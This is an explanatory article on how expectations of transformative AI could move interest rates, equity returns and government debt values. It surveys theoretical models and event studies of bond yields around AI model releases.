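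If everyone can borrow and lend freely, unequal gains do not by themselves change the market interest rate, which is still 7%. Owners borrow 20 from workers now and repay 40 in ten years. Consumption then doubles over the decade for both groups, from 40 to 80 for workers and from 60 to 120 for owners.

But owners may be unable to borrow, since few banks would lend against the profits of a technology that does not exist yet. Workers would still want to save but would have nobody to lend to, so the yield would fall to −4%, the rate at which they no longer want to save. The rate can also change if rich people save a larger share of their income than poor people do, or if owning a machine brings an advantage that owning a bond does not.

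### A race to own capital

Households have an extra reason to buy machines in the model by Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. When transformative AI arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and AI takes over all human work. Firms go on paying for labour, but the money now goes to whoever controls the AI that does it. A household's share of this AI labour is proportional to

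(its capital / average capital)^λ

measured on the day AI arrives. If λ = 0, every household gets the same share, as though the government had given each worker a robot to do their old job. If λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital than average gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ = 4 it gets 46% more. Maresca uses λ = 1 as the baseline but thinks the true value may be much higher, because a few very rich people or companies could end up with most of the control. The model leaves open whether wealth buys control through markets or through politics.

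The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can get more only if others get less. Each household therefore saves more than it otherwise would. But in the model all households start with equal wealth and hold the same beliefs, so they all save the same extra amount and none gains a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. The households would be better off if they could all agree to save less, although the additional machines their saving funds raise their incomes later.

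The model estimates the chance that AI arrives each year by treating its arrival as the result of several breakthroughs, each with some chance of happening in any month. Both the number of breakthroughs and their difficulty are uncertain. Maresca adjusted these inputs to match two sets of forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's and those on Metaculus, with the Metaculus forecasts putting more weight on the next few years. The model leaves out extinction and uses γ = 1 and a pure time preference of about 1%.

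The table shows the real interest rates in the first year.

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | Thirty-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | Thirty-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no race) | 3.1% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 12.9% | 17.7% | 14.1% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% | 18.5% | 15.4% |

Without a race, the prospect of AI raises the thirty-year rate but hardly affects the one-year rate, because AI will probably not arrive within the year. The race raises both rates, but it raises the one-year rate more. With the Metaculus forecasts, it lifts the one-year rate above the thirty-year rate. How strongly wealth determines control makes much less difference, as long as wealth matters at all.

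Interest rates rise in the model even though households save more, because people who are cutting back now and may be much better off in a year want to borrow, and will lend only at a high rate. Households begin by saving around 80% of output, compared with about 29% under the same parameters in an economy that expects no AI. They can stop living on the remaining fifth as soon as AI arrives and the race is over. A 10% chance that their consumption will triple next year, when it would otherwise grow by 1.8%, would alone raise the one-year rate from 2.8% to about 10%.

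Without the race, households consume more than they produce for the first five to twelve years, letting the stock of machines run down.

### Why the interest rate and the return on capital separate

The extra saving pays for more machines, and each additional machine adds less to output than the one before. With Maresca's parameters, if households kept saving 80% of output for five years, the return on capital would fall from 2.8% to about 1.9%.

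Why would anyone own a machine that earns 2% when a loan pays 10%? In this model, the machine also gives its owner a claim on AI labour. Roughly speaking,

interest rate = return on capital + strategic premium

The premium is the expected value of the extra AI labour that comes with one more dollar of capital. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI arrives next year, and that the future wages of AI labour would then be worth twice as much as all existing capital. With λ = 1, a dollar of capital would bring an expected 8 cents of AI labour, so lending would have to pay about eight percentage points more than a machine earns. The true figure is lower, because a dollar is worth less to people AI has made rich. If lending paid any less, households would borrow as much as they could to buy machines. The premium disappears once AI arrives, because the shares of AI labour are then settled.

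The result depends on the assumption that bonds do not count towards a household's share of AI labour. If they did, they would earn the same premium as machines, and the interest rate would equal the return on capital. The rush to save pushes that return down, so it would lower interest rates too.

It isn't obvious which assumption is more realistic. Someone with a million dollars in government bonds could sell them when AI arrived and buy shares in AI companies, but the shares would probably have soared by then, which supports Maresca's assumption. But a million dollars in bonds gives its owner as much political influence as a million dollars in shares, and a government that divided up the gains by wealth would have little reason to exclude bonds.

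The fixed supply of AI labour also matters. If companies could create more AI workers by building more data centres, saving would increase the total supply instead of just changing who gets it. Maresca considered modelling AI labour this way but left it for later work because it would have made the model much more complicated.

The model predicts that the economy would save 80% of its output, which Maresca calls extreme. Limits on borrowing, slower automation and differences of opinion would all weaken the race. The households in the model also believe forecasts made by people who follow AI closely, whereas most real households probably expect life to go on much as before. So the model describes what would happen if nearly everyone took those forecasts seriously. Actual bond yields have stayed far below the model's, which suggests that most people don't take the forecasts seriously, or that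 the race is much weaker than in the model.

### Workers who can save only in safe assets

In Maresca's 2026 paper, the prospect of automation again makes people save more, but the extra savings go into safe assets. According to *AI could send interest rates higher*, a Blockworks newsletter article that quotes the paper, people who live on their wages and cannot buy risky assets save more "in a desperate bid to preserve purchasing power". They save so much that the risk-free rate falls to about zero.

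The Ramsey formula still works here, but g has to be the growth that bondholders expect in their own consumption. Even if the whole economy grows by 11% a year, a worker who expects none of that growth will not save less because of it. A worker with ρ = 1% and γ = 1 whose consumption grows by 2% a year would lend at 3%. If this worker comes to expect a 3% chance each year that AI will halve their consumption, they will lend at about 0%.

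If shareholders can borrow at zero and expect shares to earn over 20%, they should borrow until the rate rises. They might not do so because they can't borrow enough, or because the shares are too risky. In textbook theory, the equity premium equals γ times the variance of share returns if shareholders' consumption moves in step with their shares. With γ = 2, a premium of 6% implies a volatility of 17%, and a premium of 20% implies 32%, so shareholders would have to bear nearly twice as much risk. This is possible in an economy where workers hold only safe assets, because shareholders then bear all the risk of an AI boom or bust and still owe the workers a fixed sum.

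Both papers therefore start from the same fear, but they assume people can buy different things. In the 2025 paper everyone can buy capital, and only capital brings a share of AI labour, so anyone who wants to borrow has to offer a high rate. In the 2026 paper workers cannot buy capital and compete for safe bonds instead. AI also makes every household richer in the 2025 paper, whereas in the 2026 paper the workers who hold the bonds fear that it will make them poorer.

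Many real workers can buy shares, at least through a pension, but few own enough to replace their wages. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year and has $50,000 in an index fund. If AI halves their wage and triples the fund's value, the $100,000 gain covers a little over three years of lost wages. This worker still has good reason to save more, but could do so by buying shares, which would weaken the effect on bonds. The 2026 model is therefore most convincing for people who have little money to invest or don't trust the stock market.

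According to Blockworks, Maresca does not think the second paper refutes the first, and says they "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". A range that wide makes it hard to infer anything about AI from the level of interest rates. The abstract on Marginal Revolution describes the fall in bond yields as muted at all maturities, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. If investors expected this future, today's yields might be almost the same as if they expected no transformative AI.

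### AI shares as insurance

People who fear losing their income to AI might buy shares in AI companies, which should gain if that happens. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who do this to insure against a "singularity", a sudden acceleration of AI that displaces their consumption. As with any insurance, they are willing to pay more than the average payout would justify. Listed AI shares are also scarce, because much of the AI industry's capital is in private hands. This raises their price further, and a higher price for the same profits means a lower expected return.

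This is the opposite of the high return on shares in Maresca's 2026 paper. The disagreement is over whether shareholders become richer or poorer when AI succeeds. If they become rich, their shares pay off when they least need the money, so they will hold shares only for a high return. They will accept a low return if AI's success would make them poor, because the shares would then pay off when they most need the money. AI could enrich some shareholders, such as a company's founder, and impoverish others, such as a lawyer whose job it takes.

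Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface. AI agents wrote the rest and revised it until it passed a series of tests. The paper also argues that the government could make up for the missing insurance with transfers, especially if AI made the economy grow so fast that the cost of taxation hardly mattered. If workers expected such transfers, they would have less need to buy AI shares or safe bonds, so a credible promise of support could raise interest rates before AI had automated anything.

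### Rich households that save more

Chow and colleagues argued that if AI enriched only a small elite, its wish to spend the money would push interest rates up. The economist Ricardo Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, assumes instead that people save a larger share of their income as they get richer. In his model workers spend all their wages, while capitalists own all the capital and value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. Once their consumption and wealth have stopped growing, the interest rate is

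R = ρ / (1 + θW)

Here W is the capitalists' wealth and θ measures how much they enjoy having it. If θ is zero, the rate equals ρ however rich they are. But if ρ is 5% and their wealth quadruples, raising θW from 0.25 to 1, the rate falls from 4% to 2.5%, because wealthier capitalists will hold on to their money for a smaller return.

AI raises W by moving income from workers to capitalists. It also delays diminishing returns to investment. An extra machine usually adds less than the last because there are fewer workers to operate each one, but AI capital supplies its own labour. The return on capital therefore stays flat while firms are deploying AI, and falls only when something else, such as electricity or data, runs short. Because the return holds steady while capitalists accept lower and lower returns, the economy can settle either with little capital and little AI, or with much more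 of both and a lower interest rate.

Investors who price everything correctly would never move the economy from the first state to the second, high-capital state, because the capital that would justify that state's prices does not exist yet. But investors might move it there by mistake. Suppose they believe AI capital earns four percentage points a year more than it does. They bid up share prices, companies invest more, and the interest rate rises to match the return investors think they are getting.

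As the profits fail to appear, investors become less optimistic. Their estimate of the extra return after t years is x₀/(1 + h₀t), where x₀ is the initial estimate and h₀ measures how quickly they start to learn. If h₀ is 0.2, the four-point error shrinks to two points after five years and one point after fifteen. If companies have built enough by then, the economy continues to the high-capital state and interest rates end up lower than before the boom. Otherwise, the economy returns to where it started.

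Investors who bought at the peak lose money either way. Workers in the high-capital state earn more than before, but their share of total income is smaller. During the boom, the interest rate exceeds the actual return on capital by the size of the investors' mistake, and afterwards the two are equal again. A saver who lent during the boom could therefore do better than one who bought shares, the reverse of the usual pattern.

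Caballero does not estimate how long the boom would last or how far rates would move, and he describes his charts as illustrative. The lower rate also applies only after growth has stopped. While capitalists' consumption is still growing, the interest rate is ρ − θc + g, where c is their consumption and g is its growth rate. If their consumption grew by 30% a year, g would add 30 percentage points to the rate, far more than their taste for wealth would probably subtract. So the model is a plausible account of a large but temporary investment boom, but a weaker reason to expect low rates during explosive growth.

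### Safer government debt

Researchers usually measure the risk-free rate by the yield on US government bonds, but those bonds are only as safe as the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that good news about AI could lower yields by improving those finances.

The government repays its debt out of primary surpluses, which are tax revenue minus all spending except interest. Faster growth raises revenue slightly more than proportionally, because higher incomes push people into higher tax brackets. Spending responds much less, because the cost of Medicare depends mainly on how many people turn 65, and a state pension, once someone starts drawing it, rises with prices rather than wages.

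The paper uses rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. If productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, revenue falls by $572 billion but mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Faster growth should have roughly the opposite effect. Applied to the CBO's thirty-year forecast, these rules imply that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. An extra half a point would raise it by $6.5 trillion, and debt would reach about 124% of GDP in 2055 instead of 172%.

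The debt has a market value of $32.1 trillion, so a gain of $1.3 trillion is about 4%. Kung and Paron put the resulting fall in nominal yields at about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. A 4% rise in price implies a fall of about 100 basis points if the bonds' average duration is four years, and about 70 if it is nearly six. In the larger estimate, 39 basis points come from lower expected inflation, 44 from a smaller term premium and 17 from the extra that investors will pay for safe assets they can easily sell. The part due to expected inflation would not lower the yield on TIPS.

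The authors still assume that growth raises real interest rates, about one for one with productivity growth. With constant rates, the extra 0.1 points of growth would add $2.5 trillion to the value of the debt, and the rise in rates roughly halves that gain. In their account, the yield on a perfectly safe asset rises, but the yield on government bonds falls because the government becomes more likely to repay in money that has kept its value.

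The effect cannot continue at the same rate for long, though. By the same arithmetic, half a point of extra growth would raise the value of the debt by 20%, which implies that yields would fall by three to five percentage points, or most or all of the yield on a typical government bond. Bondholders receive only the payments they were promised, so once these are safe, further surpluses mostly benefit taxpayers. Congress may also return the money to taxpayers before then. The paper notes that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the surpluses of the late 1990s.

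Transformative AI would also make the calculation less reliable in other ways. The rules of thumb describe an economy in which most people work and pay tax on their wages. If AI moved that income to companies and their owners, revenue might rise more slowly than GDP, while millions of people without jobs would need support. The value of the debt also depends entirely on surpluses after 2055, because the authors expect those of the next thirty years to be worth minus $12.5 trillion. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world before 2055 has little reason to rely on a budget forecast for later years. The argument works best for a modest rise in growth, and so for the small changes in yields that follow ordinary news about AI.

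### Building data centres

In a March 2024 column, the economist Tyler Cowen predicted that real interest rates would rise for a considerable time, after falling for four decades. The conventional explanation for the fall was that richer societies have more savings to lend. Cowen expected an AI boom to create extremely high demand for capital spending. He also thought AI would make capital more productive, so borrowers could afford to pay higher rates.

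Households don't need to know anything about AI for this mechanism to work. If a company borrows $10 billion for a data centre, it competes for savings with everyone else who wants a loan, including people who think AI is a fad. Rates can therefore rise even if nobody saves less because they expect to get rich.

The size of the effect depends on other investment. In *How is AI influencing interest rates*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Horwich (2026) reported in August that data centres were pushing rates up but that lower investment in housing was offsetting this for the time being. High interest rates may have contributed to the lower housing investment, since expensive mortgages discourage building. Horwich adds that AI is also pushing rates up by raising some prices and by leading people whose investments have gained from it to spend more. AI might eventually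 reduce inflation by making production cheaper, but this was not yet evident.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models how AI and longer lives affect returns on capital. An improvement in AI raises the return on every kind of capital, and on AI capital most of all, because firms want more of it. Longer lives lower all these returns because people save more for retirement. Yango proves that these opposite effects do not depend on the particular form of households' preferences. The share of Americans aged 65 or over is due to rise from about 17% in 2022 to 23% by 2050, so population ageing could hide part of AI's effect on interest rates. If AI itself led to treatments that lengthened people's lives, the two effects would occur together.

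In Yango's main scenario, AI raises wages, and its boost to output is largest at the start and then fades. The model is therefore a better guide to the present building boom than to a world in which AI does most of the work. Demand for capital should weaken once companies have built most of the data centres they want. If AI has also reduced wages by then, workers will spend less, and the natural rate could fall below its level before the boom. Rates could therefore rise in the next few years and still be much lower later.

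The table shows whether each mechanism raises or lowers expected returns. A dash means the mechanism does not imply a direction by itself.

| Mechanism | Risk-free rate | Return on shares | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single household expects faster growth | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Households race to own capital | Rises to 10–16% for one-year loans | Falls, but owners also gain AI labour | Falls |
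| Workers can save only in safe assets | Falls to near zero | Rises, with an equity premium above 20% | Probably rises |
| Investors buy AI shares as insurance | – | Falls for AI shares | – |
| Rich households save more: during the boom | Rises | Investors expect a rise but earn less | Falls or stays flat |
| Rich households save more: after the boom | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Growth makes government debt safer | Rises, but government bond yields fall | – | – |
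| Companies build data centres | Rises | Rises | Rises, most for AI capital |

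## 2025 and 2026: how bond yields moved when AI models were released

In theory, good news about AI could raise or lower bond yields, depending on who owns the bonds and what those people expect AI to do for them. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, but AI companies announce new models on known dates and bonds trade every working day, so economists can check how yields usually move around a release. US yields have usually fallen, by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, although they may have risen around the release of models that anyone can download.

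### How an event study works

An event study compares an asset's price shortly before and after news. If a drug company's shares jump 20% on the day a trial succeeds, investors probably think the result made the company about 20% more valuable. The same reasoning works for a thirty-year bond. Its price on Monday reflects what investors believed then about the next thirty years, so a different price on Friday reflects what they learned in between.

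Investors learn about many things in a week, so the change in yields around a single event proves little. On 15 October 2026 the ten-year US Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points during an AI scare that made investors worry about growth. According to *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026), two inflation reports that came in above forecasts would normally have pushed the yield up that day. Three weeks later AI shares crashed, and Brooks found that long-term yields hardly moved. Averaging over many events helps, because unrelated news should push yields up around some of them and down around others.

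Government bonds suit this purpose better than AI shares, whose prices also move with expected profits. Shares do react to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares companies whose shares had recently been the most and least sensitive to AI. Over the three days around 29 releases by leading developers, the most sensitive group outperformed the least sensitive by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around 36 releases by other developers. Releases by leading developers therefore seem to give investors new information. But investors could react this way even if they expected AI to make some companies rich and leave most people's lives unchanged.

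### Yields around 30 release dates

The economists Andrews and Farboodi published the main study of bonds in July 2025 and a heavily revised version in July 2026. The later version covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies whose models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. It counts only major updates to each company's main series of models, which gives 30 release dates from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025, 16 of them in 2025.

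For each release date, the study looked at yields from 15 trading days before to 15 after, and then from 30 trading days before to 30 after, about six weeks on each side. The windows start before the release because news leaks. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a model's release. A fall of that size raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%. Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS both fell, more clearly at long maturities than at short ones. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks might explain some of this, but two or three weeks is a long time for traders to have known how good a model was, and something unrelated to AI could have caused the early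 fall.

The windows overlap. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the 38 months of the study contain only about 800 trading days. The average day therefore falls in more than two windows, and the average day in 2025 falls in nearly four, so a simple average would count some market movements several times.

Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by estimating the usual change in yields on each day relative to a release. If a Tuesday came five days after one release and three days before another, they treat that day's change as the sum of the usual change five days after a release and the usual change three days before one. They then add up the estimates from the first day of the window to the last to get the total effect. This works if every release has the same effect. Andrews and Farboodi concede that if some releases matter much more than others, the estimates mix their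 effects together, but they think an imperfect correction is better than none.

However, no correction can add more data. Several releases came within days of each other, such as GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If releases less than ten days apart count as one event, the 30 dates reduce to 23 events.

### Could the fall be chance?

Bond yields move all the time, so some sets of 30 dates will show a fall just by chance. Andrews and Farboodi use two tests to find out how often this would happen.

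The permutation test repeats the whole calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the real release dates with random trading days, with the same number in each year as there were real releases. If releases have no effect on yields and were equally likely to happen on any trading day of the year, the real result should look like a typical result from random dates. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the real one if those assumptions hold.

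Real releases may not be random in this way, because a company might rush out a model when a rival releases one. The time-shift test therefore preserves any bunching by keeping the real release dates and shifting the yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. It assumes that yields behaved in much the same way throughout the period. It also needs many months of data after the last release, so it excludes releases after 7 July 2025, leaving 22.

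Testing many bonds at once makes it more likely that at least one will show a striking result by chance. To account for this, the corrected *p*-values in the table are calculated by comparing the most extreme result among all the yields with the most extreme result from the fake dates or shifted yields.

| Window on each side of the release | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days | 0.039 | 0.080 |
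| 30 trading days | 0.132 | 0.150 |

Only one of the four results is significant at the usual 0.05 level. Using two windows also makes it more likely that at least one result looks significant by chance. Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller *p*-value for each test to allow for this, which gives 0.078 and 0.16. I would call this suggestive evidence that yields fall around releases in general. The evidence is stronger for some individual bonds. For example, in the permutation test with the short window, the *p*-value for the ten-year Treasury yield is below 0.01 before the correction.

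### Forecasts that moved closer

A new model can disappoint people as well as impress them, so Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases using forecasts on the site Metaculus of when someone will first announce a general AI system. The system has to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control a robot and do well on tests of knowledge. They counted 17 releases as news of faster progress because the median forecast moved closer during the 15 trading days on either side of the release, and 13 as news of slower progress because it moved further away.

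Yields fell mainly around the 17 "faster" releases. The table gives the corrected *p*-values for both groups.

| Test and window | 17 "faster" releases | 13 "slower" releases |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation, 15 days | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation, 30 days | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time-shift, 15 days | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time-shift, 30 days | 0.120 | 1.000 |

This is better evidence than the result for all 30 releases, but it does not prove that the two groups differ. With 13 releases, a real but modest fall could easily be statistically insignificant. A third, more direct test ranks the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the two rankings. In the short window, their correlation is about 0.5 to 0.6 for bonds of ten to twenty years, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.003. Long-term yields tended to fall more when a release brought the forecast further forward.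 In the long window, the correlation is about 0.2 and could well be chance (*p* = 0.441).

Yields did not rise around the "slower" releases, which is odd because if faster progress lowers yields, slower progress should raise them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases may not have been bad news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "slower" releases and 1.3 points around the "faster" ones, which would make the "slower" releases good news too, only less so. But nearly all of those changes came in 2022 and 2023, because by autumn 2023 the forecast was already above 95% and had little room to rise. The question therefore provides almost no evidence about the later releases.

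Other events could also have caused the falls. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation leaving out one, two or three releases at a time, in every combination. Yields still fell around the remaining "faster" releases, but leaving out certain pairs or trios made the result statistically insignificant.

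They also adjusted for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. Then they drew their fake dates only from days with another scheduled event, such as a Federal Reserve meeting, an inflation or jobs report, a Treasury auction or a technology conference. The fall in long-term yields around "faster" releases remained significant each time. These checks make it less likely that AI companies happened to release models at times when yields usually fall. The checks cannot rule out coincidence, because each of the 17 windows lasts several weeks, and a lot of other news that no index captures could have moved yields in that time.

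### What changed from the 2025 version

The 2025 version by Andrews and Farboodi used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese company DeepSeek as a fifth developer. It looked at 5 or 15 trading days on each side of a release and compared the median change in yields with the median for randomly chosen dates. It did not correct for overlapping windows or divide the releases by how forecasts moved. The median fall was more than 10 basis points for most maturities, with a *p*-value of 0.038 for both the thirty-year Treasury yield and the thirty-year TIPS yield.

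Yields moved by ordinary amounts around the releases, mostly downwards. The authors had expected releases to bring important news, some good and some bad, which would move yields further than usual but in no consistent direction. Andrews had also thought that any consistent change would be upwards, and in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* he called the fall "very, very surprising".

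The first version stopped at the end of 2024, partly to avoid the tariff announcements and other policy changes of 2025. The new version includes 2025, and more than half of its dates come from the period the first version left out. This makes unrelated news a bigger concern, but it also provides a partial test on new data. The estimated yield changes for "faster" releases are negative in all three periods (up to the end of 2023, in 2024, and in 2025), though 2024 adds little evidence because it had only three such releases.

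Some of the dates are also debatable. The first version put the release of xAI's Grok 1.5 in March 2024, and the second puts it in May. Such choices matter less when the window is as long as twelve weeks.

### Less growth, or less chance of an extreme outcome

In the Ramsey formula, the real rate falls if investors expect slower growth, see less chance of dying or become more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi use forward rates to try to work out which of these changed around the releases. Forward rates are the yearly rates that bond prices imply for a period starting in ten years. A change in expected growth or in the yearly chance of an upheaval moves all these rates by about the same amount. Greater uncertainty about long-run growth adds up over time, so it lowers the most distant rates the most.

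Real forward rates fell by an average of 0.098 percentage points per release. The fall was nearly the same for near and distant years, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. Under r = ρ + m + γg, if only expected growth changed and γ = 2, investors lowered their forecast of annual growth by 0.098/2 = 0.049 percentage points. If only m changed, they lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. A combination of the two would also fit. The 2025 version estimated a fall in the chance of an extreme outcome about twice as large, 0.208 points per release.

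An extreme outcome here means either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, and we can't tell from bond prices which of the two investors have in mind. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of extinction before a bond matures and a 20% chance of abundance. That leaves a 70% chance that the bond's payment will be useful to them. If they lower either the chance of extinction to 7% or the chance of abundance to 17%, this rises to 73%, and the bond's price rises by about 4% in both cases.

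Investors seem to have changed their minds about more than these extremes. At maturities of nine years or more, ordinary Treasury bonds gained more than TIPS maturing in the same year. If only the chance of an extreme outcome had changed, both would have gained the same percentage. The most likely reason for the difference is that investors came to expect lower inflation in the long run, which matters only in futures where people still use money.

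The estimates become hard to believe when added up. If γ = 2, expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points over 30 releases, which is most of normal US growth. If γ is about a half, as the data of Chow and colleagues suggest, the fall would be 0.196 points per release and 5.9 points in total.

The other interpretation has a similar problem. For the yearly chance of an extreme outcome to fall by 2.93 points in total, it must have started at least that high. A yearly chance of 2.93% would by itself add about 2.9 points to long-term real rates, yet the thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022 was only 1.6%. The chance could have started lower if investors became more hopeful or fearful between releases and then less so around each one, but it is hard to see why they would. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible,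 so I trust the direction of the change more than its size.

Yields fell most when forecasters thought that general AI had come closer, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict. Perhaps bondholders expect AI to make them poorer or to make rich people save more, as in some of the models above. They may also expect AI to make government debt safer, but then the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the "faster" releases, and it mostly did not. (Andrews and Farboodi looked only at five-year insurance, which is a poor guide to the government's finances in the 2050s.) Farboodi told MIT Sloan that investors might fear that AI will displace workers or benefit entrepreneurs at everyone else's expense, but that she had no specific evidence for either explanation.

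Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, meaning AI that has a large and lasting effect on living standards, with or without explosive growth. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A fall of 10 basis points is ordinary for a bond yield, and it could happen because investors expect slightly lower inflation or slightly weaker wages. If the pattern is real, it shows that news about AI matters to people who trade government bonds, but not how much change they expect from AI.

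### Models that anyone can download

The four companies in the 2026 study have closed main models, meaning they keep the models' workings private. Others release open-weight models. They publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download, modify and run the model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) repeated the analysis of Andrews and Farboodi with 24 closed models and 23 open ones, including releases by Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek up to August 2025.

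He too found that yields fell around closed releases. He also found that they rose around open ones. The table shows the change in yields, in basis points, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. The ranges cover the different versions of his calculation.

| Bond | Closed releases | Open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-year Treasury | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
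| Thirty-year TIPS | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

When Björkegren combined all the releases, the two effects nearly cancelled out and the total was not significantly different from zero. He calculates that Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 estimates, taken at face value, imply that two years of AI releases lowered long-term Treasury yields by 1.5 percentage points, which is puzzlingly large given that those yields averaged about 4.25%. If open releases pushed yields back up, the overall effect could have been small.

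But it creates another puzzle, because open and closed models use much the same technology. If investors were only updating their beliefs about how fast AI is improving, yields should move in the same direction for both. Björkegren suggests open models may lead a wider range of companies to invest, for example in computers to run their own versions, which would require them to borrow. Investors may also think open models will spread the gains more widely, or that they are more dangerous. Either belief would raise yields in the simple model.

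The evidence that yields rose around open releases is weaker than the evidence that they fell around closed ones. For the thirty-year Treasury yield, the *p*-values are between 0.04 and 0.08 for the rise and 0.01 or less for the fall. When Björkegren used medians instead of averages, yields still rose around open releases, but mostly by no more than they often did around random dates. The evidence for a difference between the two groups is stronger than the evidence for the rise alone. He pooled all the release dates and divided them at random into two groups thousands of times, and these divisions rarely produced a gap as large as the real one.

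Overlap is again a problem. With 47 models in less than three years, the average trading day falls in about two of his windows, often one for an open model and one for a closed model. The calculation then has to divide that day's change between them, and an error that makes one effect too low can make the other too high. Such errors can't be the whole explanation for the opposite effects, because the medians, which involve no such division, also move in opposite directions by about 10 basis points each.

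Björkegren also divided the releases in other ways. Yield movements did not differ consistently with a model's performance, how far it was behind the best one, or whether the developer of an open model was Chinese. They also did not differ consistently with whether Metaculus forecasts moved closer or further away, which conflicts with the main result in the 2026 paper by Andrews and Farboodi. The samples differ, since half of his models are open and his data end four months earlier. Among closed models alone, his estimates show larger falls in yields when forecasts moved closer, but they are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the "faster" releases, but the result was less statistically significant. The link between forecasts and yields therefore depends considerably on which models are included.

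### AI news and the natural rate

If releases of leading AI models lower yields, they cannot explain why real interest rates have risen. Most estimates of the US natural rate, or r*, have gone up by about one percentage point since 2020, and many economists attribute the rise to either AI or growing government debt. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested both explanations in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*

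Surveys and economic statistics cannot provide a daily estimate of the natural rate, so the study derives one from the prices of TIPS and other Treasury bonds. It uses four models to estimate the short-term real rate that investors expected five to ten years ahead. All four remove the term premium, and two also adjust for the difficulty of trading TIPS quickly.

Then they added up only the changes within three-day windows, from the day before each event to the day after. The events were 52 pieces of news about taxes and government spending, the regular meetings of the Federal Reserve, and 26 AI release dates, mostly those of Andrews and Farboodi up to September 2025. They corrected one date, moving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from the end of January 2025 to 11 December 2024. The table shows the total change in the natural rate, in basis points, from its low point in 2020 or 2021 to September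 2025.

| Days counted | Average of the four models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +116 | +96 to +147 |
| Around government budget news | +23 | +17 to +34 |
| Around AI releases | −28 | −35 to −23 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −23 | −39 to −6 |

Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise in bond yields. AI releases account for none of it, since yields fell around the release dates. That fall was spread fairly evenly over the dates and was borderline significant in most of the statistical models.

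Bond yields fell by more than the estimated natural rate did. The ten-year TIPS yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day over the 75 days in the AI windows, or about 97 basis points in total. It rose by a total of about 2.6 percentage points over all the other days since the start of 2020. The fall in the natural rate accounts for only about 30 of the 97 basis points, so most of the drop in the yield must have come from lower expected rates in the next few years or from smaller premiums for risk and illiquidity.

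Those 97 basis points amount to less than 4 per release, compared with about 10 in Andrews and Farboodi's longer windows. Christensen and Rudebusch prefer short windows because less unrelated news falls within them and because investors have a financial incentive to react quickly. But a three-day window misses any reaction to earlier leaks. Yields fell in both the short and long windows, which is reassuring because an inflation report two weeks before a release could distort the longer windows but not the shorter ones. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, though, because they use nearly the same releases.

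Investors might not react to AI news when it arrives. The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand found that almost all of the long decline in US bond yields before 2020 took place in the three days around Federal Reserve meetings. One explanation is that investors wait for the Federal Reserve's view before changing their own beliefs about the long run. If they had treated AI news this way, the natural rate should have risen around Federal Reserve meetings, but it fell.

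AI could still have raised real rates in ways these windows would not capture. Christensen and Rudebusch point out that investors may learn more from companies' earnings calls, rumours and watching businesses gradually adopt AI than from model releases. Borrowing for data centres can also push rates up in weeks when nobody releases a model.

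## 2026: the rise in real yields and the dispute over its cause

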